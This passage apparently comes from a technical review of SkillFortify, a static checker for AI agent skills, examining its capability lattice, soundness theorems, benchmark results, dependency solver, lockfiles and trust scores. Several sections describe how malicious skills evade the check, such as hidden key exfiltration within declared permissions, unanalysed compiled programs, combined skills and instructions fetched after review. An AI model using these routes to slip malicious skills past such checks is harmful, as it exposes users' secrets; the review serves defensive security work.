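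### Eight resources and four levels

SkillFortify sorts everything a skill might use into eight resource types: `filesystem`, `network`, `environment` (the variables that hold settings and often keys), `shell`, `skill_invoke` (calling another skill), `clipboard`, `browser` and `database`. For each type, a skill has one of four access levels:

NONE ⊑ READ ⊑ WRITE ⊑ ADMIN

The symbol ⊑ means "is no higher than". READ lets a skill observe a resource, WRITE also lets it change the resource, and ADMIN also lets it grant or withdraw other parties' access. A capability pairs a resource with an access level, as in (network, READ). The capability (filesystem, WRITE) covers (filesystem, READ) but gives no access to the network.

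A skill's capability set assigns one of four levels to each of the eight resources, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sets. One set is below another only if its level is no higher for any resource. The sets form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two elements have a lowest element above both, called their join, and a highest element below both, called their meet. The join takes the higher of the two levels for each resource. If one script needs (network, READ) and another needs (network, WRITE) and (filesystem, READ), the join of their capability sets is WRITE for the network, READ for the file system and NONE for the other six resources.

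The declared set comes from the skill's manifest. The common skills standard has no field for such pairs, and Bhardwaj's example skills add fields such as a `capabilities` list containing `read_env`. SkillFortify compares the declared and inferred sets only if the skill declares capabilities. If a skill has only the standard's fields, users would presumably have to rely on the threat patterns and their own reading of the inferred capabilities.

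### From a skill's text to its inferred capabilities

The parser breaks a skill into commands, references to environment variables, web addresses and code blocks. Each feature it finds sets a minimum level for one resource:

| Feature found | Inferred capability |
|---|---|
| Web address | (network, READ) |
| HTTP POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE | (network, WRITE) |
| Shell command | (shell, WRITE) |
| Reference to an environment variable | (environment, READ) |
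| Keyword for reading a file | (filesystem, READ) |
| Keyword for writing a file | (filesystem, WRITE) |
| Call to another skill | (skill_invoke, WRITE) |
| Keyword for the database, clipboard or browser | READ or WRITE on that resource, depending on the operation |

ADMIN does not appear in the right-hand column. A script that gives other users access to a folder needs (filesystem, ADMIN) under Bhardwaj's definition, but these rules would infer WRITE at most. They also treat a reference to an environment variable as READ even if the script changes the variable. The inferred level can therefore be too low even for features that the parser finds. Using higher levels in the table would fix both problems.

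The second phase uses a catalogue of threat patterns, each with a regular expression (a formula for matching text), a severity from LOW to CRITICAL, and one of Bhardwaj's six attack classes. For example, a command that downloads a script and passes it straight to a shell is CRITICAL, and code that evaluates other code at runtime is HIGH.

This phase also includes a check that Bhardwaj calls information flow analysis. The rule used in the evaluation reports any skill that contains both an encoding function and an untrusted network address, whether or not data passes from one to the other. Parts of the paper describe a more complex check, as the name suggests, in which SkillFortify follows data from a source, such as a password, to a destination.

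### Abstract interpretation

Nobody can run a skill on every possible input. *Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, replaces the values in a program with summaries and calculates with those. An analysis of `summarise.py` might replace "reads `sales.xlsx`", "reads `budget.xlsx`" and every similar case with "reads some file". If the summary covers everything the program could do, anything it rules out cannot happen. The analyser Astrée uses this method to prove that flight software for the Airbus A380 has no runtime errors.

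SkillFortify summarises a skill by its capability set. Two functions connect the summaries with the program. The abstraction function α takes a set S of program states and returns, for each resource, the lowest level that covers every access in S. The concretisation function γ works in the other direction, taking a capability set a and returning every state whose accesses stay within a. The two functions form a *Galois connection* if, for every S and a,

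α(S) ⊑ a ⟺ S ⊆ γ(a)

The summary α(*S*) fits within a permission set *a* exactly when *a* allows every state in *S*. Suppose *S* contains states in which a skill reads a spreadsheet and downloads a web page. Then α(*S*) is READ for the file system and the network, and NONE for the rest. If *a* allows READ on both, the summary fits and *a* allows every state in *S*. If *a* allows access only to the file system, the summary does not fit and some states in *S* are outside γ(*a*). The analyser can therefore compare eight levels instead of checking an enormous number of states.

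The summary also has to remain correct as the program runs. Let F be the real effect of one step on a set of states, and F♯ the analyser's rule for the same step. The rule is sound if

α(F(S)) ⊑ F♯(α(S))

The left side runs the step and then summarises the result. The right side applies the rule to the earlier summary. A sound rule may overestimate the program's access but never underestimates it. If the rules for every kind of step are sound, so is the analysis of the whole program. For a loop, an analyser normally repeats its rule until the summary stops changing. SkillFortify needs only one pass because its rules check whether a feature is present, and a second pass would find the same features.

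SkillFortify lists the features it finds and takes the highest level for each resource. This calculation is easy to get right, but finding every feature that matters is much harder, and Bhardwaj's proof does not show that the parser does so. The lemma about the rules covers only states "matching the detected pattern", so it leaves out any access that matches no pattern. SkillFortify also depends on a catalogue that Bhardwaj describes as necessarily partial. An analyser like Astrée works from the meaning of every construct in the programs it accepts, so it does not miss an operation merely because nobody listed it.

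### A declared READ and an HTTP POST

Suppose a skill called `rate-lookup` converts amounts between currencies. It declares only (network, READ) and contains these two lines of Python:

```
rates = requests.get("https://rates.example/latest")
requests.post("https://rates.example/usage", json={"amounts": amounts})
```

The first line downloads exchange rates. The second sends the user's amounts to the same service. SkillFortify's rules handle the skill in three steps:

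1. **Inference.** The web addresses imply (network, READ), and the POST implies (network, WRITE).
2. **Join.** The higher level is WRITE, so the inferred set Cap_I has WRITE for the network and NONE for everything else.
3. **Comparison.** The declared set Cap_D has READ for the network, and WRITE is higher than READ.

Bhardwaj defines the violations of a skill s as the resources on which the inferred level is not within the declared one:

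Viol(s) = {r : Cap_I(s)(r) ⋢ Cap_D(s)(r)}

For `rate-lookup`, Viol(s) = {network}, so SkillFortify reports a violation. This is a reason to inspect the second line, but it does not show that the author is dishonest. Some services accept ordinary queries by POST, and the author may have forgotten to update the declaration. SkillFortify would also give the same warning if the POST were in code that never runs.

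A dishonest author could avoid the warning by declaring (network, WRITE). The comparison is therefore useful against such an author only if someone also asks why a currency converter needs that permission.

### What the two theorems cover

Bhardwaj's soundness theorem concerns a skill's behaviour when it runs. If Viol(s) = ∅, then for every run of s and every access in that run to a resource r at level ℓ,

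ℓ ⊑ Cap_D(s)(r)

The proof joins two inequalities:

ℓ ⊑ Cap_I(s)(r) ⊑ Cap_D(s)(r)

The first holds if the inferred set covers everything the skill does. The second holds because SkillFortify found no violations.

The static confinement theorem concerns ops(s), the operations in the skill's text, and cap(o), the capability that an operation o requires. If Viol(s) = ∅, every o in ops(s) requires a level no higher than the one declared for its resource. Bhardwaj proves this by induction over sequences, branches, loops and function calls, but it follows almost immediately from the definitions, because Cap_I is the join of the capabilities of all the operations in ops(s), and no single operation can exceed the maximum.

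The soundness theorem is harder to establish because its first inequality fails whenever a run includes an access that the parser did not extract. In a revised version of the paper, Bhardwaj limits the claim and describes the implementation as sound with respect to "the operations it extracts". These do not include a command that a script assembles from fragments at runtime or a web address that it reads from a file. Bhardwaj calls such an operation outside the theorem and not a counterexample to it. But the theorem's wording still covers every access in every run, so the operation would be a counterexample. The wording should match the narrower claim. If E(s) is the set of extracted operations, the defensible version is:

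If Viol(s) = ∅, then ℓ ⊑ Cap_D(s)(r) for every o in E(s) with cap(o) = (r, ℓ).

This is the static confinement theorem with E(s) in place of ops(s), so the two theorems amount to one guarantee.

Bhardwaj acknowledges that the guarantee also does not cover what a model does after reading a skill's prose. An instruction to copy an attacker into the user's emails could therefore pass the permission check if it contained no command, address or other feature that the parser recognises.

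The project page for the first release of SkillFortify advertised "mathematical proof that your skills are safe", which the theorem does not support. The revised paper describes the result as being about capability confinement, not malware detection. That description is accurate if it is limited to extracted operations.

### Two skills that pass the check

Bhardwaj's paper does not discuss the next two cases, which are hypothetical. The reasoning about them is this report's own, based on the paper's definitions.

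A skill called `sheet-upload` sends a spreadsheet to the user's accounting service. It declares (filesystem, READ) and (network, WRITE), and it needs both. The author adds code that reads the user's private SSH key and sends it to a different address. The inferred permissions are still (filesystem, READ) and (network, WRITE), so the check finds no violation.

No access exceeded its declared level in this case, so the theorem holds, but the attacker still has the key. A capability in SkillFortify does not specify which file a skill may read or which address it may contact. Bhardwaj's claim that a skill passing the check "cannot exfiltrate data" is therefore too strong. Lowering the declaration to (network, READ) might not help, since a script can put data in the address of an ordinary GET request. The threat patterns might flag the key's file name, but that would be a separate text search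 with no proof behind it.

The second skill, `chart-maker`, declares only (shell, WRITE). Its SKILL.md tells the agent to run a compiled program from the skill's folder, and the program connects to the internet. The parser extracts the command and infers (shell, WRITE), which matches the declaration. It does not analyse the compiled program, so the inferred network level remains NONE. The parser also misses network access by programs already on the user's machine, many of which normally use the network.

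The gap may extend to ordinary scripts. In describing the parser, Bhardwaj mentions commands and code blocks embedded in a skill's main file, but not separate files in a `scripts/` folder. If the parser does not read those files, even `sheet-summary` could pass the check with a script that uploads the spreadsheet.

A stricter rule could treat (shell, WRITE) as permission to use every resource, because a shell command can start almost any program. This would close the gap in the second case, but nearly every skill that runs a script would have to declare all eight resources, so users would learn very little from the declarations.

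Two skills can also create a risk together that neither creates alone. If one skill has only (filesystem, READ) and another has only (network, WRITE), both can pass the check. An agent that loads both can read a private key with the first and send it with the second, because the skills share the model's context. Bhardwaj leaves the analysis of such combinations to future work.

### Capabilities as references to single objects

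The word "capability" has an older and stricter meaning in computer security. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the idea in a 1966 paper on computers that run several programs at once. In this tradition, a capability is an unforgeable reference to a particular object, such as a file, combined with a right to use it. A program that knows a file's name still can't open the file unless it holds the reference. Mark Miller extended the idea into the *object-capability* model in his 2006 dissertation.

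Bhardwaj lists four ways for a program to obtain a capability. A program can hold the capability from the start, create an object and receive the only reference to it, receive part of its creator's authority, or get a reference from another program that already has one. In a system that follows these rules, the agent could give `sheet-upload` a reference to `sales.xlsx` and a connection to the accounting service. The skill could then send the file to the service, but it could not open the private key or contact another address. The compiled program in `chart-maker` could not use the network unless another program passed it a connection.

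Object capabilities would therefore stop both hypothetical attacks, but they would not prevent misuse of the objects the skill legitimately receives. For example, if the attacker ran the accounting service, the skill could still send the spreadsheet to the attacker.

A SkillFortify pair such as (filesystem, READ) covers a whole category of objects. The skill's author writes the pair in a manifest, whereas in the object-capability model authority has to come from someone who already holds it. Bhardwaj defines capabilities as unforgeable references when describing a future sandbox, but in the static check they are only labels that set an upper limit.

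The difference also matters when one skill calls another. Bhardwaj requires the called skill to have no more authority than the caller:

Cap_D(child) ⊑ Cap_D(parent)

A research skill that may read files but not change them could not give a helper permission to write files. But it also could not limit the helper to one document, because the model has only four levels of access, each covering the whole file system. With object capabilities, the skill could give the helper a reference to that document and nothing else.

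Sergio Maffeis, John Mitchell and Ankur Taly proved in 2010 that untrusted code stays within the authority it is given if it is written in a capability-safe language, where code can use a resource only if it holds a reference to it. Bhardwaj uses their result to support a theorem about a runtime sandbox that SkillFortify does not yet provide. Ordinary Python and shell are not capability-safe. A script in either language can open any file the user's account can read by specifying its path, so something outside the script would have to restrict its access.

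### A second formal analysis

In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) also applies abstract interpretation to skills, but with more specific permissions. An effect can include a summary of its target, such as `(net.egress, *.example.com)` for outgoing connections to hosts under one domain. In Metere's example, a skill fetches and summarises web pages from that domain, but the analysis finds that its script also writes to a cache folder, which the manifest does not declare. The person deploying the skill can then extend the manifest or have the script changed. Metere considers such outdated declarations the most common problem that the static analysis catches in practice.

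This detail could stop `sheet-upload` from stealing the key, since the manifest could limit reading to one folder and connections to one service. However, Metere's formal definition of containment omits these targets and requires only that the names of the capabilities used, such as `fs.read` and `net.egress`, appear in the manifest. The theft would pass under that definition, although the worked example's more detailed comparison could catch it. The definition would have to compare folders and hosts as well to match the example.

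More specific permissions also require the analyser to work out their targets. If a user chooses a file while the skill is running, the analyser cannot determine its path beforehand and has to allow for any file. A legitimate skill would then have to declare broad permissions or fail the check.

Metere's rule for skills like `chart-maker` is stricter than SkillFortify's. If a script starts a program that the analyser has not examined, the analyser assumes the program can have "every effect", and the skill fails unless its manifest allows everything. The rule also covers code that a script generates at runtime. Metere argues that skills needing such code should not aim for FORMAL, the highest of four verification levels.

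The analysis also handles prose differently, because Metere assumes that the model may request any action and relies on the agent's software to refuse those outside the manifest. An instruction hidden in SKILL.md therefore needs no separate analysis, as long as the software intercepts every request. A model could still reveal a secret in an ordinary message, which uses no declared capability, and Metere lists this among the remaining risks.

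Metere's soundness theorem assumes an analyser that never misses an effect, but the published code does not meet that assumption. It checks Python, shell, and JavaScript or TypeScript scripts with regular expressions, which match only the forms their author anticipated. The code's description also mentions the "every effect" treatment for generated code, but not for other programs that a script starts. Metere reports 53 passing unit tests, which check that the code behaves as designed but do not measure how many malicious skills it catches.

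A further part of Metere's method searches for sequences of actions that would change something without a matching entry in the audit log. The worked example uses a solver called Z3 to cover sequences of up to 100 actions. The published code instead goes through the sequences one by one, and for |D| declared capabilities and K actions there are

(|D| + 1)^K

of them. The example skill ends up with three capabilities, so 100 actions would give 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ sequences, far more than any computer could check. Metere puts the practical range at up to 10 capabilities and 8 actions, which is about 214 million sequences. The example's result therefore depends on the solver, which the published code does not include by default.

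These gaps matter because once a skill is rated FORMAL, the software stops asking the user to approve irreversible actions that the manifest allows. If the analysis missed an effect or the manifest is too broad, the user loses a chance to notice the problem.

### Results on SkillFortifyBench

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on SkillFortifyBench, which contains 540 skills generated by a program. Half are malicious, each with one of 13 types of attack. The skills are divided equally among Claude Code skills, OpenClaw skills and MCP server configurations, which Bhardwaj also counts as skills. A skill counted as detected if SkillFortify reported at least one finding of MEDIUM severity or higher.

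It found 250 of the 270 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 270 benign ones. Precision was therefore 100%, recall 92.59% and F1 96.15%.

| Attack type | Skills found |
|---|---|
| Code execution, file tampering, privilege escalation, hidden (steganographic) exfiltration, reverse shells, cryptocurrency mining | 126 of 126 |
| Exfiltration over HTTP | 28 of 30 |
| Exfiltration over DNS | 17 of 18 |
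| Credential theft | 29 of 30 |
| Encoded payloads | 25 of 26 |
| Prompt injection | 21 of 24 |
| Typosquatting | 4 of 8 |
| Dependency confusion | 0 of 8 |

Twelve of the 20 missed skills used deceptive names. An analyser cannot recognise dependency confusion from a single skill, because it would need to know the names of a company's private packages. Detecting typosquatting likewise requires a list of legitimate names, which SkillFortify does not have. Bhardwaj does not explain how SkillFortify found four of the eight typosquatting skills, but something else in them presumably triggered a finding. MCP configurations accounted for 14 of the 20 misses. Bhardwaj attributes the lower recall for these configurations to how little text they contain, often just a command and its arguments.

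The first release of SkillFortify reported an F1 of 96.95% and a recall of 94.12%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because with no false alarms that F1 corresponds to detecting 254 of 270 malicious skills, a recall of 94.07%. The revision lowers the number detected to 250. It also reverses an earlier result about information flow analysis. The information flow rule fired 44 times on the malicious skills, but the pattern search had already flagged the same skill each time, so removing the rule left the total at 250.

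The soundness theorem does not guarantee the absence of false alarms. It sets a lower limit on the permissions the analysis infers, but no upper limit. An analyser that inferred ADMIN on all eight resources for every skill would be sound, but it would report a violation for every benign skill that declared less.

The revised paper explains this and attributes the result to the severity threshold and to how the program generated the benign skills. These were designed to use only what they declare, without unnecessary network access or commands. Real skills often run programs and contact websites for legitimate reasons, and Bhardwaj says that a collection of such skills would be a harder test. However, the revision still states elsewhere that soundness guarantees that every finding is a genuine violation, which reverses the meaning of the theorem.

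The malicious half of the collection also favours SkillFortify, because Bhardwaj drew the threat patterns and the test attacks largely from the same sources, including reports on ClawHavoc and a study of malicious tools called MalTool. A high score shows that the patterns recognise the kinds of attacks they were written for. It is little evidence of how well the permission check works, since Bhardwaj acknowledges that the formal part of the analysis does not add detections. Bhardwaj reports a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 1.4% for the false alarm rate, but it applies only to skills like those the program generates.

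### An independent test

In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested SkillFortify on skills from several public collections. For their hardest test, they set aside 839 malicious and 545 benign skills from three collections, including SkillFortifyBench. They used the same MEDIUM threshold as Bhardwaj. SkillFortify flagged 25.3% of the malicious skills and 49.9% of the benign ones, so benign skills were about twice as likely to be flagged.

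All of SkillFortify's false alarms in the test came from the ATR Skill Security Benchmark, where it flagged 272 of 455 benign skills (60%). It flagged none of the other 90 benign skills, which came from its own benchmark. This agrees with Bhardwaj's result, but the ATR false alarms show that the result predicts little about other skills.

SkillFortify's detection rate for malicious skills can be estimated in a similar way. Wang and colleagues used the Claude Code part of SkillFortifyBench, where SkillFortify found 87 of the 90 malicious skills in Bhardwaj's test. If it found the same number in their test, it found only about 125 of the other 749 malicious skills, or 17%. Together with the estimate for benign skills, this reproduces the macro-F1 of 0.254 that they report without SkillFortifyBench. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising malicious skills and one for recognising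 benign skills. By these estimates, SkillFortify flagged benign skills in the two outside collections at more than three times the rate of malicious ones.

The test is weaker evidence of SkillFortify's low recall than of its false alarms. The researchers gave the scanners only each skill's main file, so SkillFortify could not have found an attack in a separate script. The missing files do not explain the false alarms, since more text would normally add findings. Recall may also be low because most of the malicious skills came from SkillHarm, a collection researchers built by inserting attacks into skills. Its attacks may be unusually hard to detect from the main file.

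## Resolving dependencies, locking versions and scoring trust

SkillFortify's permission check examines one skill at a time, but a skill may need other skills, each of which may exist in several versions. Bhardwaj gives SkillFortify a solver to choose a combination that works and a *lockfile* to make later installations match it. The lockfile records the exact versions and content hashes of the installed skills. SkillFortify also gives each skill a trust score, meant to help users decide whether to install it.

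### Choosing versions with a logic solver

The solver works on an *Agent Dependency Graph*, written (S, V, D, C, Cap). S is the set of skill names, and V gives the available versions of each skill. For each version, D lists the skills it depends on, C lists the skills it conflicts with, and Cap gives the capabilities it needs. A dependency can specify a range of versions, such as `>=2.0.0`.

The user supplies a list of requested skills and a set 𝒜 of allowed capabilities. For every version v of every skill s, the solver creates a variable x(s,v), which is true if the installation includes that version. Five families of logical clauses restrict these variables:

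| Family | Rule | Form of each clause |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | An installation has at most one version of a skill | ¬x(s,v) ∨ ¬x(s,w), for v ≠ w |
| C2 | It has an acceptable version of each requested skill | x(s,w₁) ∨ x(s,w₂) ∨ … |
| C3 | Each skill brings an acceptable version of its dependencies | ¬x(s,v) ∨ x(q,w₁) ∨ x(q,w₂) ∨ … |
| C4 | Conflicting versions never appear together | ¬x(s,v) ∨ ¬x(q,w) |
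| C5 | No version needs a forbidden capability | ¬x(s,v), if Cap(s,v) ⊈ 𝒜 |

The general approach comes from OPIUM, a package installer that researchers described in 2007. Bhardwaj's addition is C5.

Suppose a user requests skill A, which has one version and needs any version of skill B. B has two versions, the second of which needs shell access, and the policy forbids shell access. With a, b₁ and b₂ as the three variables, the clauses are:

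- C1: ¬b₁ ∨ ¬b₂
- C2: a
- C3: ¬a ∨ b₁ ∨ b₂
- C5: ¬b₂

C2 makes a true and C5 makes b₂ false, so C3 can hold only if b₁ is true. The solver therefore chooses version 1 of B.

If A instead required version 2 or later of B, C3 would become ¬a ∨ b₂. That clause is false when a is true and b₂ is false, so no solution exists. The solver can identify the conflicting clauses, here C2, C3 and C5, and SkillFortify turns them into an explanation. The user can then give up A or allow shell access.

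Choosing an older version can be a security risk. If B's author released version 2 to fix a flaw, the ban on shell access makes the solver choose the flawed version 1. SkillFortify can report known vulnerabilities in an installation, but none of the five families excludes versions that have them. Adding the clause ¬b₁ would exclude version 1 and, in this case, leave no solution.

C5 also depends on where Cap comes from, which the paper leaves unclear. It says C5 uses the results of static analysis but elsewhere describes Cap as a skill's declared permissions. If the solver uses declared permissions, a dishonest author can avoid the ban by not declaring shell access. If it uses inferred capabilities, it will miss whatever the parser misses.

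The common skills standard has no dedicated header field for versions or dependencies, so much of the dependency graph may be unavailable for real skills. Some installers do not use a dependency solver. gskill, a small installer, has a format for listing the other skills, commands and MCP servers that a skill needs, but its documentation describes these needs as "surfaced but never resolved", so the user has to resolve them.

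Choosing compatible versions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Bhardwaj reports that SkillFortify's solver took a median of 27 milliseconds for 1,000 skills, over five runs on synthetic graphs with random dependencies. It took 7.5 milliseconds for 500 skills, so doubling the number of skills increased the time about 3.5-fold. Speed is unlikely to be a problem at this size, although real skills could conflict in ways that random graphs do not. The solver is optional, and SkillFortify does not resolve versions without it.

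### The resolution theorem and its repair

Bhardwaj's resolution theorem has two parts. The first is that the clauses have a solution if and only if a secure installation exists. The second is that every solution gives a secure installation. The paper calls an installation I secure if it meets three conditions:

1. I contains an acceptable version of every dependency of every skill in I.
2. No two skills in I conflict.
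3. Every skill in I needs only capabilities in 𝒜.

The second part holds because C3, C4 and C5 enforce exactly these conditions, but the first part fails because the conditions don't include what the user requested. An installation with no skills meets all three conditions, so it counts as secure even when the clauses have no solution, as happens when A requires version 2 of B.

Bhardwaj's proof wrongly takes condition 1 to guarantee the presence of the requested skills, when that condition covers only the dependencies of skills already in I. The proof also assumes that an installation has at most one version of each skill, which the definition does not require. If A needs version 1 of B, another requested skill needs version 2, and the policy allows both, an installation with both versions meets the three conditions but violates C1.

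Two more conditions repair the theorem:

4. For every requested skill, I contains a version that the request accepts.
5. I contains at most one version of each skill.

These match C2 and C1, so each family of clauses now corresponds to one condition, and the equivalence follows. If the solver finds no solution, no permitted installation contains everything the user asked for.

The full proof in the paper's appendix does not fill the gap, because it concerns a different set of clauses. Those clauses require a version of every skill in the graph, even those nobody requested. They include no rule about conflicts or capabilities, so the proof does not cover C5, the part that is new for skills.

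Even the repaired theorem allows a solution to include unnecessary skills. If the graph contained an unrelated skill E that the policy permits, a solution could include E, because no clause limits installation to skills that are requested or needed. Each extra skill puts more third-party code and text on the user's machine, so an installer should remove everything that the requested skills do not need.

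### Hashes, lockfiles and bills of materials

A *content hash* is a short value calculated from a file's contents. SkillFortify uses SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

SkillFortify's lockfile, `skill-lock.json`, lists each skill's version, hash, capabilities, dependencies and trust score. At the next installation, SkillFortify hashes the downloaded skill and compares the result with the lockfile. A user who had locked one of the cloned Paperclip skills before 11 July, when the attacker added the malicious setup document, would have seen a mismatch on reinstalling it from the changed repository. If they had first locked it after that date, the lockfile would have recorded the malicious version, and every later check would have passed.

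The check's value also depends on which files the hash covers. Bhardwaj's schema refers to the hash of "the skill file", so it is unclear whether the hash covers separate scripts. The lockfile also contains a hash of its own list of skills, meant to detect tampering with the list. This second hash can detect accidental damage, but an attacker who can edit the list can also calculate a new hash. A team can reduce this risk by keeping the lockfile in version control and reviewing every change.

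By default, SkillFortify does not create a lockfile if a skill has "critical" status, which the schema defines as having any finding of MEDIUM severity or higher. In the independent test by Wang, Liu and colleagues, SkillFortify raised such findings for about half of the benign skills. Users with a similar mix of skills would often have to override the block, and might get used to doing so.

In another test, Bhardwaj created two lockfiles for each of ten configurations, and each pair was identical. This is useful because a difference between two lockfiles then reflects a real change in the skills. However, the schema requires each lockfile to include its creation time, which should make two runs differ. The test presumably fixed the clock or ignored that field.

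SkillFortify can also export a *bill of materials*, an inventory of everything in an installation, in the widely used CycloneDX format. Each entry lists a skill's identity, hash, capabilities, dependencies, trust score and known vulnerabilities. A company that learns of a flaw in version 1 of B can search its inventories for B and trace the dependencies back to A, which is also affected. The inventory has categories for skills and MCP servers but not for the Python packages that a skill's script installs, so the search could miss a flaw in one of them.

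### What a signature adds

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key approved the file. This is evidence of *provenance*, meaning who produced the file and how it reached the user, but the user still needs to know whose key it is. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, ties signatures to an existing login identity for this purpose. Bhardwaj proposes a similar system for skills, with a public log of every publication, as future work.

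Signatures would help most against impersonation. The person who cloned Paperclip could not have signed the copies as the real project, but could still have added their own valid signature, so an installer would also have to check that the signer owns the name. Li and colleagues, whose account covers incidents up to August 2026, report that no marketplace ties publication to a verified identity. They mention one curated registry that scans and signs skills before distributing them, but it is an additional channel that users can bypass.

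They also point out that a signature on SKILL.md verifies who wrote the file but not the author's intent. The ClawHavoc publishers, for example, could have signed all of their skills.

Li and colleagues propose tying the user's approval to a content hash, so that a skill altered after installation needs new approval. This would interrupt the user at every update, and people who see many such requests tend to accept them unread. Li and colleagues therefore suggest asking again only when a change exceeds some threshold. That threshold would be hard to set. The malicious copy of a presentation tool that Liu, Chen and colleagues found added only three lines to the original, so a threshold based on the size of the change would probably have let it through.

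### What installers pin

*Pinning* a component means fixing it to an exact version or hash. Several installers already do this for skills, but they cover different things. According to Astro's *lockfile* documentation, Rosie, an installer from the project behind the Astro web framework, writes one line per skill with the source, the branch or tag, the commit hash and the word `pin` or `auto`. A commit hash identifies the contents of a whole repository at one moment, so it covers scripts as well as SKILL.md. In the documentation's example, one skill is pinned to release v1.0.0, while two others follow a `main` branch and are marked `auto`. If `auto` means that the installer accepts new commits, as the name suggests, the lockfile records a malicious update but doesn't prevent it. The example's entry for a skill in a local folder is marked `pin` but has no hash.

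The documentation for skm, another small installer, is more explicit about updates. The skm update command never changes the version of a skill pinned to a full commit hash or an archive's SHA-256 hash, but it looks up branches and tags again. A repository's owner can move a tag to a different commit, even though the usual names, such as v1.0.0, make tags look permanent.

rsclaw, an unofficial client for ClawHub and other registries, stores only one hash per skill, that of SKILL.md. An attacker could therefore replace `summarise.py` in the spreadsheet skill without causing a mismatch.

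Some tools also use the word "sign" loosely. *OpenClaw Signet*, an add-on listed on ClawHub, "signs" installed skills by recording SHA-256 hashes of their contents. It can detect changed, added or removed files, but the hashes don't show who wrote the skill. ClawHub's own scan rates the add-on as suspicious and recommends a review before use.

Users who choose a suitable installer can pin a skill's files today, but signatures from verified publishers are rarely available. Li and colleagues want the skills standard to require pinned dependencies, so that pinning would no longer depend on each author's or user's choice.

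### Code and instructions that arrive later

A hash of a skill's files does not cover anything the skill downloads when it runs. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* describes an attack through unpinned Python packages. A lockfile would miss this attack because a malicious package release leaves the skill's own hash unchanged.

Pinning can close this route if it covers all of the script's direct and indirect dependencies. SafeDep notes that the Python standard for such scripts recommends pinned versions but leaves them optional, so a malicious author can omit them. The installer or a separate tool therefore has to check that versions are pinned. eyebrow, a small scanner, does part of this by resolving MCP servers from the JavaScript registry npm to an exact version and hash, resolving git sources to a commit, and reporting any source that it cannot pin.

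Instructions on a web page are harder to pin. Li and colleagues call a skill that fetches its instructions at runtime "a pointer rather than a specification". In the AIR experiment, researchers changed a web page after the skill had passed review, and the hash of the skill's files stayed the same. A publisher's signature on those files would also have remained valid.

eyebrow records the security certificate of a remote server, but a certificate identifies the server and not the text on its pages. AIR controlled the address before and after the change, so its certificate could have stayed the same. An installer could store a hash of the page itself, though routine corrections to the page would then cause mismatches too. A more practical solution is to copy the page into the skill before review, so that the skill's own hash covers it, and to review any later copy as an update. This is impossible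 for a skill whose purpose is to read live pages.

Li and colleagues conclude that signing a skill's own files cannot ensure the integrity of its supply chain, because the skill may fetch code and instructions after it is signed. The objection is correct, and it applies equally to SkillFortify's lockfile. It is less serious for software packages, because an installer can lock their exact versions. Li and colleagues say that locking them would take skill authors almost no effort.

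### The trust formula

SkillFortify's trust score combines four signals, each between 0 and 1. Provenance (Tₚ) reflects who published the skill and whether they signed it. Behaviour (T_b) is the result of the static analysis. Community (T_c) covers usage, age and reviews, and history (Tₕ) covers past vulnerabilities and incidents. With the default weights, a skill's own score is

T = 0.3 Tₚ + 0.3 T_b + 0.2 T_c + 0.2 Tₕ

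A skill with dependencies also takes on the risk of the least trusted one. If trans(s) is the set of all direct and indirect dependencies of s, the *effective score* is

T_eff(s) = T(s) × min T(d), for d in trans(s)

A skill with a score of 0.8 whose weakest dependency scores 0.5 has an effective score of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Twenty dependencies at 0.5 would give the same result, although each is another opportunity for an attack, so the score should not be read as a probability that the skill is safe.

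SkillFortify also multiplies the effective score by e^(−0.01t), where t is the number of days since the skill's last update. The score therefore halves every ln 2 / 0.01 ≈ 69 days, so a score of 0.85 falls to about 0.35 after 90 days without an update and 0.14 after 180. Bhardwaj justifies the decay with research on abandoned software packages, but acknowledges that a half-life of about 139 days would be closer to the timescale in that research.

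The decay lowers the score of a small, finished skill that needs no updates. Any new release resets the decay, and SkillFortify then recalculates the signals, so the attacker's change to the Paperclip clones would have counted as maintenance. The formula for T_eff uses the dependencies' original scores, before decay, so a skill updated yesterday can depend on one abandoned years ago without any reduction for the dependency's age.

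### Labels that the signals do not support

SkillFortify converts the score into one of four labels. Bhardwaj models them on SLSA, a framework that grades software by the evidence about how it was built.

| Effective score | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Unsigned |
| 0.25 to below 0.50 | Signed |
| 0.50 to below 0.75 | Community verified |
| 0.75 and above | Formally verified |

The labels name specific kinds of evidence, but the score can reach each threshold without that evidence. Take a skill with no dependencies and signals of 1 for provenance, 0.2 for behaviour, 1 for community and 1 for history. Its score is

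0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76

SkillFortify would label this skill "formally verified" despite its poor analysis result. Even if its behaviour signal were 0, which the paper reserves for critical violations, the skill would score 0.70 and count as "community verified".

A new skill from an anonymous author can also be labelled "community verified" before anyone has used it. If the analysis finds nothing and the absence of past incidents counts as a clean history, the signals are 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the resulting score of 0.5 is enough for that label. A new malicious skill that the scanner missed would get the same label. Bhardwaj suggests that a company could require at least this level for skills in production, but that rule would also allow the malicious skill.

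Separate requirements for each label would avoid these results. "Signed" could require a valid signature, and "formally verified" could require an analysis that finds no violations, regardless of the other signals. The score could still rank skills within a label.

### Monotonicity and prediction

Bhardwaj proves that the score is *monotone*, meaning that it does not fall if one or more signals rise and none falls. This follows because the weights are never negative, so raising a signal cannot lower the weighted sum. The result also holds for the effective score if the dependencies' scores do not change.

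The appendix adds the condition that no decay applies. If a skill scores 0.50 and new reviews raise its community signal by 0.1, its score rises to 0.52. After a week without an update, decay lowers the score to about 0.48, below where it started, even though all the new evidence was positive.

Monotonicity means that the score never falls when its inputs improve, but it does not show that those inputs have anything to do with safety. A score that counted only downloads would be monotone, and attackers have inflated download counts on skill marketplaces. A formula that gave every skill 0.5 would also be monotone. Bhardwaj argues that monotonicity gives authors a reason to improve their skills, since improvement never lowers the score. Fake reviews never lower it either, because they raise the community signal just as real ones do.

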